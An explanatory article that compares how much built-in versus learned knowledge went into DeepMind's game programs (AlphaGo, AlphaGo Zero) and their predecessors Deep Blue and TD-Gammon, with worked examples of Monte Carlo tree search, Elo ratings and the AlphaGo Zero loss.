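# Built-in versus learned knowledge in game-playing AI: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar compared

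## The kinds of knowledge a game program can be given

In machine learning, built-in knowledge is anything a system's designers supply before it starts to learn. Researchers have long used games to study it, since the rules are exact, the result is clear and a computer can play millions of practice games. Between 2015 and 2019 the London company DeepMind produced a series of programs that differed sharply in how much built-in knowledge they had. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, learned from records of human games and from facts about the board that programmers computed for it. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero began with random moves and little knowledge beyond the rules, and became stronger than AlphaGo. DeepMind used human games again for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

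DeepMind used the phrase "tabula rasa" (blank slate) for AlphaZero, which makes the contrast between built-in and learned knowledge sound cleaner than it is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports superhuman play "given no domain knowledge except the game rules". Its methods section lists what the program received, including the typical number of legal moves in each game, which was used to set the amount of random variation in its practice play. That is a small thing to supply, but it means that how much knowledge a program was given has to be judged item by item.

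### The knowledge checklist

Six kinds of thing can come from the designers of a game program.

1. Rules and simulator. AlphaZero had the rules of chess in a form it could run, so it could compute the position that any sequence of moves leads to and recognise the end of a game.
2. Input features. A hand-made feature is a property of the position that programmers compute for the program. AlphaGo received the number of liberties of each group of stones, meaning the empty points next to the group. A group with no liberties left comes off the board.
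3. Network structure. AlphaGo used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. This suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point, better than chess, where a pawn may move two squares only from its starting rank.
4. Search procedure. This is the code that looks ahead before each move. AlphaGo's designers wrote a Monte Carlo tree search, which a later part of this section explains.
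5. Human game records. AlphaGo learned from games that strong players had played on KGS, an online Go server.
6. Rewards and training opponents. AlphaGo got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, and it practised against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself.

The last item is easy to overlook. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned checkers by playing itself, and he found that he had to give it the intermediate goal of being ahead in pieces as well as the goal of winning. That intermediate goal is knowledge about checkers, even though the program receives it as a reward. Each case below ends with a completed checklist.

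### Learning from records and learning from play

Most of the programs learn with neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to improve the output. In game programs, networks mostly compute a policy, which gives each possible move in a position a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win from that position. AlphaGo's value ranged from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

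In supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce recorded answers, which here are human moves. The network is given a position from a recorded game, and training adjusts its weights to make the human's move more probable. This is quick because every position comes with its answer. But a program that copies people may stay at their level. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warn that even reliable expert data may limit how well a system can perform.

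Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the right answers. The program acts, receives a number measuring how well it did (the reward), and changes so as to collect more reward. In a board game the reward usually comes only at the end, after perhaps 150 moves, and the learning method has to work out which of those moves deserve the credit. The program can practice through self-play, playing against itself or its earlier versions. A program trained from scratch starts with random weights and sees no human game records, though its designers may still supply everything else on the checklist.

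Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole position. Other games have hidden information. A StarCraft II player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, and a poker player does not see the other hands. Hidden information complicates search, because a program needs a known position to look ahead from.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. Chess has about 35 moves per position and 80 turns per game, which is still far too many continuations to try. For decades chess programs relied on minimax, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes as looking ahead as far as possible while making sure to try every move, since a harmless-looking move may lead to a strong attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, instead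 samples continuations, concentrates on the promising ones and leaves others out. It worked much better than minimax in Go.

The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. It grows the tree by running thousands of simulations, each in four steps.

1. Select. The program walks down the tree from the root, at each position taking the move that scores highest under the rule below, until it reaches a position at the tree's edge.
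2. Expand. It adds the possible moves from there to the tree. The policy gives each of them a probability, and the program stores this as the move prior, written P(s,a), for move a in position s.
3. Evaluate. It estimates who is winning at the new position. Older programs did this with a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the end. A value network can give the estimate directly, and AlphaGo averaged the two.
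4. Back up. It carries the estimate back up the path and updates two numbers for every move along it: N(s,a), which counts how often the search has tried the move, and Q(s,a), the average of all the estimates that came through it. Each estimate counts as good for one player and equally bad for the other.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average estimate. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain that outliers distort the visit count less.

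The selection rule in the first step picks the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the total counts visits to all the moves from that position. Q(s,a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for exploring. P(s,a) makes the bonus larger for moves the policy likes, and dividing by 1 + N(s,a) shrinks it as the search tries the move again. The square root lets the bonus of a neglected move creep up while its rivals get the attention. The constant c sets how much exploring counts against results so far.

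An invented example shows how strongly the prior affects the search. Let c be 2, and suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position, so the square root is 10. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.20. Its score is 0.20 + 2 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.35. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 19 visits and an average of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. Move C has a prior of 0.01, one visit and an average of 0.05, so its score is 0.15. If the averages stay the same, the search will not try C again for a few hundred more simulations. If the policy had given C a prior of 0.3, its bonus would have been 3 and the search would have tried it next.

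Whatever shapes the policy also determines which moves the search explores. If the policy is learned from human games, a move that humans never consider gets a tiny prior and few visits, however good it is. With enough simulations, the average results outweigh the priors, but a program's time is limited.

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and its successor MuZero all use this rule, and *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) calls it the current standard. The rule rests partly on trial and error. Search with UCB1, an older rule without priors, has been proven to converge on the best move, whereas *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the growth of the newer rule's bonus as a heuristic. The designers also choose c, which was 5 in the version of AlphaGo that played its first professional match.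 This choice also belongs under "search procedure" on the checklist.

### Measuring strength

Researchers usually compare programs on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. The chance that player A beats player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 230 points gives 79%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Because only differences matter, the scale needs a reference point, and Silver and colleagues used the rating of the professional Fan Hui for AlphaGo's. StarCraft II uses its own version, MMR (matchmaking rating).

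Elo ratings need careful interpretation because they depend on the opponents and time limits used. AlphaGo's rating came largely from games against other programs at about five seconds a move. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero work that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the Elo scale, so equal rating gaps in chess and Go are not quite the same achievement.

### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

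Long before DeepMind, two IBM programs had taken nearly opposite approaches. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, credit many special-purpose chess chips working in parallel, a search that looked deeper along critical lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. An evaluation function does the same job as a value network, but people write it. Programmers usually list features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety and give each a weight, and the program adds up the results. Deep Blue's designers set out to capture the evaluation terms found in chess books, and the machine applied them to about 200 million positions a second.

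Deep Blue showed that supplied knowledge combined with enormous search can beat the best human at chess. It is harder to say how much the knowledge contributed, because the match tested the whole machine at once. The approach also ties a program to its experts' opinions, which change. Gerald Tesauro observed that backgammon experts came to reject beliefs they had once held almost unanimously.

Tesauro's own program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon by self-play. Its network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. After each move it made a new estimate, and the learning rule adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one. The rule also corrected earlier estimates, by less the further back they were in the game. At the end, it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. In its first games the program played at random, and a game could last thousands of moves. Tesauro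 admits in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that he did not expect this to work.

He trained three kinds of network and tested each against Gammontool, a commercial program that beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%.

| | Human-trained, raw board | Self-play, raw board | Self-play, hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | yes | yes | yes |
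| Input features | number of checkers at each location | the same | the same, plus a set of expert concepts |
| Network structure | at most one hidden layer, up to 40 units | the same | one hidden layer, 80 units |
| Search procedure | compares the positions one move ahead | the same | the same |
| Human game records | over 15,000 expert-labelled positions | none | none |
| Rewards and training opponents | none | result of the game; itself | result of the game; itself |
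| Best win rate against Gammontool | 59.4% | 66.2% | 73% |

The first two columns make a good experiment because the inputs and network sizes match. The network that taught itself beat the one that learned from experts by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Tesauro suggests that a network that copies experts gets into complicated positions it cannot handle, whereas one that learns from its own games at least learns the positions it tends to reach. But the amount of data also differed. The best self-taught network played 200,000 games, or at least ten million positions, while the expert data contained only 15,000 positions. Self-play may have won partly because it can keep generating new data.

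The comparison that tests hand-made features is weaker evidence. Adding them raised the win rate from 66.2% to 73%, and the result against Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games, from 50% to nearly 60%. But the network with features also had twice as many hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) and played over 300,000 games. Tesauro had found that larger networks and longer training both helped, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from those changes instead. A proper ablation, which removes one component of a system to measure its contribution, would have trained the same large network for the same time without the features. Tesauro also found that the network given only the raw board had learned something like features of its own, with one hidden unit responding to who was ahead in the race and another to the chances of an attack.

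Tesauro built the released versions of TD-Gammon on the network with features, and they came to play nearly as well as the best humans. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a 40-game session that the former world champion Bill Robertie won by a single point. The program also changed how people played certain opening rolls. For three decades experts had deliberately left a checker exposed, but TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and within a few years the old one had almost vanished from tournaments.

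*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) reports disappointment that several attempts had failed to repeat Tesauro's success with self-play in backgammon when applied to Othello, Go or chess. Tesauro thought much of that success came from the dice, which push a self-playing program into varied positions. He warned that without dice, a program may settle into a narrow set of positions and a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. For chess and Go, he expected the learner to need some added source of randomness, and perhaps a better description of the position than the raw board.

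That left the value of built-in knowledge open, and Tesauro's table gives evidence on both sides. Self-play did better than training on human records, but hand-made features probably helped self-play. The DeepMind programs raise the same question on a far larger scale, usually with several items of the checklist changing at once. When does supplying knowledge help a program, when does it limit the program, and how could one tell?

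## AlphaGo: human games, hand-made features and search

AlphaGo suits these questions well because DeepMind measured many of its parts separately as well as together. Silver and colleagues (2016) describe the 2015 version, AlphaGo Fan, which had four learned parts: a policy trained on human moves, a faster and cruder policy for rollouts, a policy improved by self-play, and a value network. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) calls these fairly standard pieces that DeepMind combined at very large scale.

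### Predicting human moves

Training began with supervised learning. The data consisted of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the server's scale. DeepMind set aside a million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer policy network on the rest. The training data included all eight rotations and reflections of each position, because the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. Training took three weeks on 50 GPUs.

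A program written by the designers first turned each position into 48 feature planes, which gave the network more than the locations of the stones. Each plane was a 19 × 19 grid with one number per point of the board. A count, such as a group's liberties, took several planes, with one marking the stones whose group had one liberty, the next marking those with two, and so on up to eight or more.

| Feature | Planes | What it marks |
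|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | own stone, opponent's stone or empty point |
| Constants | 2 | all ones, all zeros |
| Turns since | 8 | how long ago a player placed the stone |
| Liberties | 8 | liberties of the stone's group |
| Capture size | 8 | opposing stones that a move here would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | own stones that a move here would expose to immediate capture |
| Liberties after move | 8 | liberties of the group once the move is on the board |
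| Ladder capture and escape | 2 | whether a move here wins a ladder for the attacker or the defender |
| Sensibleness | 1 | whether the move is legal and leaves the player's own eyes open |

In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to a single liberty, often chasing it in a zigzag across the whole board. An eye is an empty point surrounded by one player's stones, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture.

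Silver and colleagues say that the features come directly from the rules, apart from the ladder feature, which they call a simple tactical one. That is fair for stone colour and liberties, but several other planes supply a little of the analysis a player would do. Capture size and self-atari size encode the results of looking one move ahead, and the ladder planes encode the result of a small search that the network would otherwise have to work out. Sensibleness includes advice as well as rules, because filling one's own eye is legal but usually foolish.

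### What the features bought

The hand-made features seem to add very little to the network's accuracy. With all of them, it predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test set, and with only the board and the move history it predicted 55.7%. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. The 57.0% network was also larger, with 256 filters (pattern detectors) per layer compared with 192. At equal size, with each position seen in one orientation, the gap is only 0.7 points.

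That makes it more surprising that the features mattered so much in actual games. The networks in the next table all have 192 filters. Each played against the network with all 48 planes, first choosing moves directly and then guiding AlphaGo's search.

| Input | Human moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
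| Plus move history (12) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| Plus liberties (20) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| All features (48) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The network with only stones and history won 34% of its games when used in the search, a deficit of about 115 Elo points, although it predicted human moves nearly as well. Adding liberties did not improve prediction, but the network won more games. This is probably because the features help most in the few tactical positions where a mistake loses a group of stones, and those positions barely affect an average over a million positions. The table has no error margins, so the differences between neighbouring rows are less certain than the difference between the top and bottom rows. These runs also do not test whether a larger network or longer training would have made the features unnecessary.

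More accurate predictions also took longer. The 57.0% network averaged its predictions over all eight board orientations, which took 55 milliseconds per position, compared with 4.8 for the 192-filter network. When the slower network guided AlphaGo's search, AlphaGo won 5% of its games. DeepMind therefore used the 192-filter network against Fan Hui and picked one random orientation for each evaluation during the search. Earlier researchers had built the board's symmetry into the filters themselves. Although the symmetry is real, Silver and colleagues report that building it in this way hurts larger networks, because it stops them from detecting particular asymmetric patterns.

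### A fast policy made of small patterns

The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, which was far too slow for rollouts, so DeepMind trained a second policy that took 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster. For each candidate move, this policy checked which patterns from a long list matched, added up their weights, and turned the totals into probabilities, without the layers of a neural network.

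The list has nearly 110,000 entries. Of these, 69,338 describe the 3 × 3 area around the candidate move by the colour and liberties of each neighbouring point, and 32,207 describe a 12-point diamond near the previous move. Another 8,192 are shapes for nakade, a move into the space that captured stones have left, which stops the opponent from making two eyes there. The remaining few are common-sense checks, such as whether the move saves stones from capture or is next to the previous move. People chose the kinds of pattern, and supervised learning on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server, set the weights. A slightly larger "tree policy", with a further 32,000 patterns and the distance to the last two moves, gave the search temporary move priors until the slower network had computed its own.

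The rollout policy predicted 24.2% of human moves. According to Silver and colleagues, it contained less hand-made knowledge than the rollouts of the best Go programs of the time. It was still the part of AlphaGo with the most hand-made knowledge. Google DeepMind (2017) later wrote of "a small number of hand-engineered features" in these versions, a phrase that describes the network's inputs much better than the rollouts.

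### Improving the policy by self-play

DeepMind then copied the supervised policy and let the copy play its own earlier versions, from a pool that grew by one every 500 updates. The variety of opponents kept the policy from adapting too closely to its current self. After each game, the training rule changed the weights in proportion to

z × (the gradient of log p(a|s))

for every move a that the policy had played in a position s. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that move more probable, and z is the result, +1 or −1. So a win made all the policy's moves in that game slightly more likely, blunders included, and a loss made them all less likely. This is crude, but good moves turn up more often in won games, and over 10,000 batches of 128 games the errors largely average out. On a second pass through the whole pipeline, DeepMind replaced z by z minus the value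 network's estimate, so that winning an already won position changed little. That gave a small improvement.

After one day of training on 50 GPUs, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy it started from. The two networks had the same structure and inputs, so the gain of at least 240 Elo points can be attributed to self-play. Without any search, the new policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% against Pachi, but it was a different network, so self-play accounts for only part of the difference.

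AlphaGo played better when its move priors came from the supervised policy than when they came from the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This fits the selection rule, because if a policy puts nearly all its probability on one move and that move is wrong, the search is slow to try the others. But the explanation is a guess (they write "presumably"). They do not say how large the difference was, or report testing whether spreading out the self-play policy's probabilities would have helped.

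As a result AlphaGo Fan never consulted its strongest policy during a game. The self-play policy influenced play only through the value network.

### Learning to judge positions

The value network was trained to estimate the result of a game if the self-play policy played both sides from the given position. This result is a substitute for the result under perfect play, which nobody can compute.

DeepMind first trained such a network on the KGS games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so 29 million positions provided only 160,000 independent results. The network's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual results) was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on unseen games.

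To reduce this memorising, DeepMind generated over 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play. In each game, the supervised policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play policy finished the game for both sides. DeepMind kept only the position right after the random move. After training on this set, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions, so almost no memorising remained.

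The human data fell short because there were too few games, and no archive holds 30 million games between strong players. Even with the KGS records, memorising could be avoided. In their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues avoided it by training a single network on those records to predict both moves and results, with a low weight on the results. The self-play set also had some human influence, since a policy that imitated people had chosen the openings.

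On positions from expert human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the self-play policy and used 1/15,000 of the computation.

### Mixing the two estimates

For each new position s in the search tree, AlphaGo computed

V(s) = (1 − λ) · v(s) + λ · z

Here v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast rollout from that position, and λ sets the mix. DeepMind used λ = 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the combined value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, but the search averages thousands of them. The value network approximates the outcome of strong play with some error, while a rollout scores its final position exactly but reaches it through weak play.

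The learned policy also made several older techniques unnecessary. Most Go programs of the time pooled statistics about a move across different positions, and many used an opening book. AlphaGo did neither, and Silver and colleagues found that pooling gave no apparent benefit once a policy network supplied the prior probabilities for moves.

DeepMind ran a tournament between variants of AlphaGo to see what each component contributed, using one machine and five seconds per move. Variants without a policy network used the pattern-based tree policy for move priors.

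| Variant | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network alone | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts alone | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, was rated 1,929. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts by 713 and removing the value network by 474. The complete program won at least 95% of its games against every other variant.

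The ranking of the components is less certain. By these ratings, the rollouts, with their hand-made patterns, added more strength than the value network. But the variant without a value network won only 61% of its games against the variant without rollouts, rather than the roughly 80% expected from the rating gap. Hardware differences can also change ratings this much. In a separate test, cutting AlphaGo from eight GPUs to one lowered its rating by 709 points, as much as removing the rollouts did. Rollouts ran on CPUs and the networks on GPUs, so the variant without rollouts may also have left computing power idle.

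All of these variants relied on human games, because each used at least one of the policy network, the rollout policy and the tree policy, which had all learned from them. The tournament is a good ablation of AlphaGo's components, but it cannot measure how much the human games contributed.

### The matches

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponent four free stones at the start, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version distributed over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

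The distributed version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal match, once by 2.5 points and four times by resignation. They also played five informal games at a much faster pace, and Fan Hui won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but made up for it by choosing positions better and judging them more precisely.

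Five months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo played its famous move 37 in the second game, and Lee won the fourth. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the last game was close until the end, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

AlphaGo Lee was a stronger program than the one Fan Hui had faced. In the 2017 paper Silver and colleagues list what had changed:

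- The value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with its search running. In AlphaGo Fan the self-play policy had produced those games on its own.
- DeepMind repeated this several times, so that a better value network led to better games, and those trained the next value network.
- Both networks were larger, with 256 filters per layer, and trained for longer.
- The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, which evaluated positions faster.

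The paper rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, so AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between them. The newer version had better self-play games, bigger networks and faster chips, and because these changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the gain. AlphaGo Lee kept the hand-made features and the rollouts.

### AlphaGo's checklist

| | AlphaGo Fan | Changes in AlphaGo Lee |
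|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | yes | none reported |
| Input features | 48 planes for the policy network, 49 for the value network; nearly 110,000 patterns for rollouts | none reported |
| Network structure | separate convolutional policy and value networks, 192 filters per layer | 256 filters per layer |
| Search procedure | MCTS with move priors from the supervised policy; average of value network and rollout | none reported |
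| Human game records | 29.4 million KGS positions for the policy; 8 million Tygem positions for the rollouts | none reported |
| Rewards and training opponents | win or loss; earlier versions of itself for the policy, the self-play policy on both sides for the value network | AlphaGo with search on both sides for the value network |

The last two rows are both filled because AlphaGo already combined human data with self-play. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that after studying expert games it played "hundreds of thousands of games against itself". The 2016 pipeline used far more than that, with about 1.3 million self-play games to improve the policy and over 30 million more to train the value network, compared with 160,000 human games for the supervised policy. During a match, a network trained to imitate human players proposed the moves to examine. Half of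 each move's evaluation came from a network trained on self-play, and the other half from rollouts with weights fitted to human games.

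## AlphaGo Zero: the same game without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random weights and trained without human games. DeepMind had already used search to help train AlphaGo Lee's value network, and for AlphaGo Zero it used search to train the whole network. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

That score does not isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a new network, simpler inputs and a new way of learning. DeepMind ran other comparisons that separate some of these changes, and their results are more mixed.

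### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero's training is a version of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position. Policy improvement changes the policy to prefer moves that lead to better positions. Go has far too many positions to list, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps with a neural network and MCTS:

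1. The network takes a position and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 to +1.
2. MCTS runs 1,600 simulations from the position. It uses p for the move priors and v to judge each new position it reaches, with no rollouts.
3. The program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, called π. A move that received 400 of the 1,600 visits gets 0.25.
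4. The program chooses a move using π and searches again from the next position, until the game ends. The rules then give the winner, recorded as z: +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights so that p moves towards π and v towards z. The improved network guides the next games.

π is usually a better policy than p because the search has put p to the test. If p favours a move that loses a group of stones ten moves later, some simulations run into the loss, the move's average falls and the visits go elsewhere. In the final ratings of Silver and colleagues, the bare network, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055 Elo, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. The same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185.

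Step 5 is much like AlphaGo's supervised learning, except that the network learns to match the results of its own search instead of human experts' moves. Once the network can approximate π without searching, the next search starts from better priors and produces an even better π.

The first searches have almost no information to guide them, because p and v are random. Real information enters only when a simulation reaches the end of a game and the rules determine the winner. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook, who later rebuilt the method in *ELF OpenGo*, expected this knowledge to spread backwards from the endgame to the opening. Their program did learn the first 60 moves a little later than the rest, but it learned the middle and end of the game at nearly the same rate.

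Tesauro had expected self-play in Go to need added randomness, and AlphaGo Zero added it in two ways. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it drew its move at random according to π, and after that it played the most visited move. It also added noise at the root of each search, where each move's prior was 75% of the network's probability plus 25% of a random number. If the network gives a move 0.01 and the noise gives it 0.2, its prior becomes 0.0575, nearly six times as high. The search will then look at the move, but can still reject it.

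A policy can get better at beating its latest version while getting worse in general, so DeepMind tested the network after every 1,000 training steps. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them.

### The loss, worked for one position

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

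loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner. The cross-entropy term, −π · log p, multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, sums the results and changes the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. The term c‖θ‖², where θ is all the network's weights and c is 0.0001, is a small penalty on large weights that discourages memorising.

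Take an invented position with three legal moves.

| Move | Network's p | Visits in the search | Search's π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 | 0.125 |

The network estimated v = 0.2, and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.25 × 0.693 + 0.625 × 1.204 + 0.125 × 1.609, or about 1.13. If the squares of all the weights add up to 500, the penalty is 0.05. The loss is the sum of these three terms, about 1.82.

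Suppose training moves p to 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, and v to 0.3. The squared error falls to 0.49, the cross-entropy to 0.99 and the loss to about 1.53. The cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.90, its value when p equals π.

Move B gains probability because the search preferred it, and it would have gained just as much if the player had lost the game. AlphaGo's self-play rule treated all the moves of a won game alike, whereas AlphaGo Zero corrects each move separately. Only v is trained on the game's result, so its errors still have to average out. If players win 60% of the games from positions like this one, the average of z is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and v = 0.2 gives the smallest error over many games.

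### Two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps, each on 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The smaller run passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. During training, the smaller run rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later it played its own variations more often.

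The finished AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, which press accounts often describe as all the hardware it needed. Tian and colleagues point out that nobody outside DeepMind knows how much computing power the training took, because the paper does not give the number of machines that generated the games. According to the paper, the search for each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 150 to 200 moves took 60 to 80 seconds. To finish 4.9 million such games in three days, DeepMind must have run roughly 1,100 to 1,500 searches at once.

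### How much came from the network

AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Lee showed that a program trained from scratch can be far stronger than one built on human games. But DeepMind had changed the network, the training algorithm and the data between the two programs, and had also dropped the hand-made features and the rollouts, so the match cannot show how much each change contributed.

One experiment isolated the effect of the network's design. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks, each with 12 ordinary convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero had one residual network with two outputs. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. This makes very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind built all four combinations (ordinary or residual, separate or joined), trained each on the same 2 million self-play games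 and gave each the same search.

Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. A 600-point lead predicts winning 97% of games. The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in the main stack, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of depth. Some of the gain from combining the networks comes from speed, because at five seconds a move one network can evaluate more positions than two. Silver and colleagues think it matters more that learning both tasks at once keeps the network from overfitting to either. The combined network was better at predicting winners but slightly worse at predicting moves.

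DeepMind's own summary looks one-sided. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, grant that the other differences helped, but write that "it is the algorithmic change that makes the system much more powerful". The paper does not test the algorithm separately by applying the old and new training methods to the same network. About 1,200 Elo came from network design, and a better network also helps a program that learns from people. When trained on human games from KGS, the new network predicted 60.4% of the moves in the test set, using only the stones and their recent history as input. AlphaGo's best network predicted 57.0% with all its hand-made features.

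### Human games against self-play

That KGS-trained network was also compared directly with AlphaGo Zero. It had the same 20-block design and played with its own search, but it learned both its policy and its value only from human games. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

After three days, the self-taught network predicted 49.0% of the moves in a collection of professional games, against 54.3% for the network trained on human games. It may have been better at predicting the winners of those games. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network did this better, but their table gives the self-taught network the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207. The table is more specific, so it may be the better guide.

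Because the two networks have the same design, this comparison isolates the effect of learning from self-play instead of human games much better than the match against AlphaGo Lee does. But the amount of data differs, as it did in Tesauro's backgammon experiment, with about 30 times as many games in the self-play run as in the KGS archive. The training targets also differ, since a human record shows only the move played, while a search gives a probability for every move. The human-trained network never went on to play itself, so self-play alone beat imitation alone, but the experiment doesn't test whether human games make a good starting point for self-play.

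### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master comes closest to testing the effect of removing human knowledge. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Silver and colleagues describe it as having the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, except that, like the older programs, it began with supervised learning on human data, took AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features as input, and used rollouts. It lost to the 40-block AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, with two hours of thinking time per player.

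In a separate tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, a gap of 327 points. The formula from the first section gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.152) ≈ 0.87

or 87 wins in 100, which agrees well with the 89 in the match. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. That version would predict only 69%, and it contradicts their own remark that a 200-point lead means 75% wins.)

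"The same architecture" could mean either of two network sizes, and the paper does not state how many blocks Master had, how many games it played or how long it trained. AlphaGo Zero had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days, taking about 21 days to reach Master's level. If Master had only 20 blocks, or trained for much less time, that could account for some or all of the 327-point gap. The match also cannot separate the effects of Master's three additions. The rollouts might have weakened Master while the human games did no harm, or the reverse, and the result would look the same.

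A clean test of the effect of human games would take two identical networks, train one on human games first and start the other from random weights, then train both by self-play for the same length of time. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not report this experiment.

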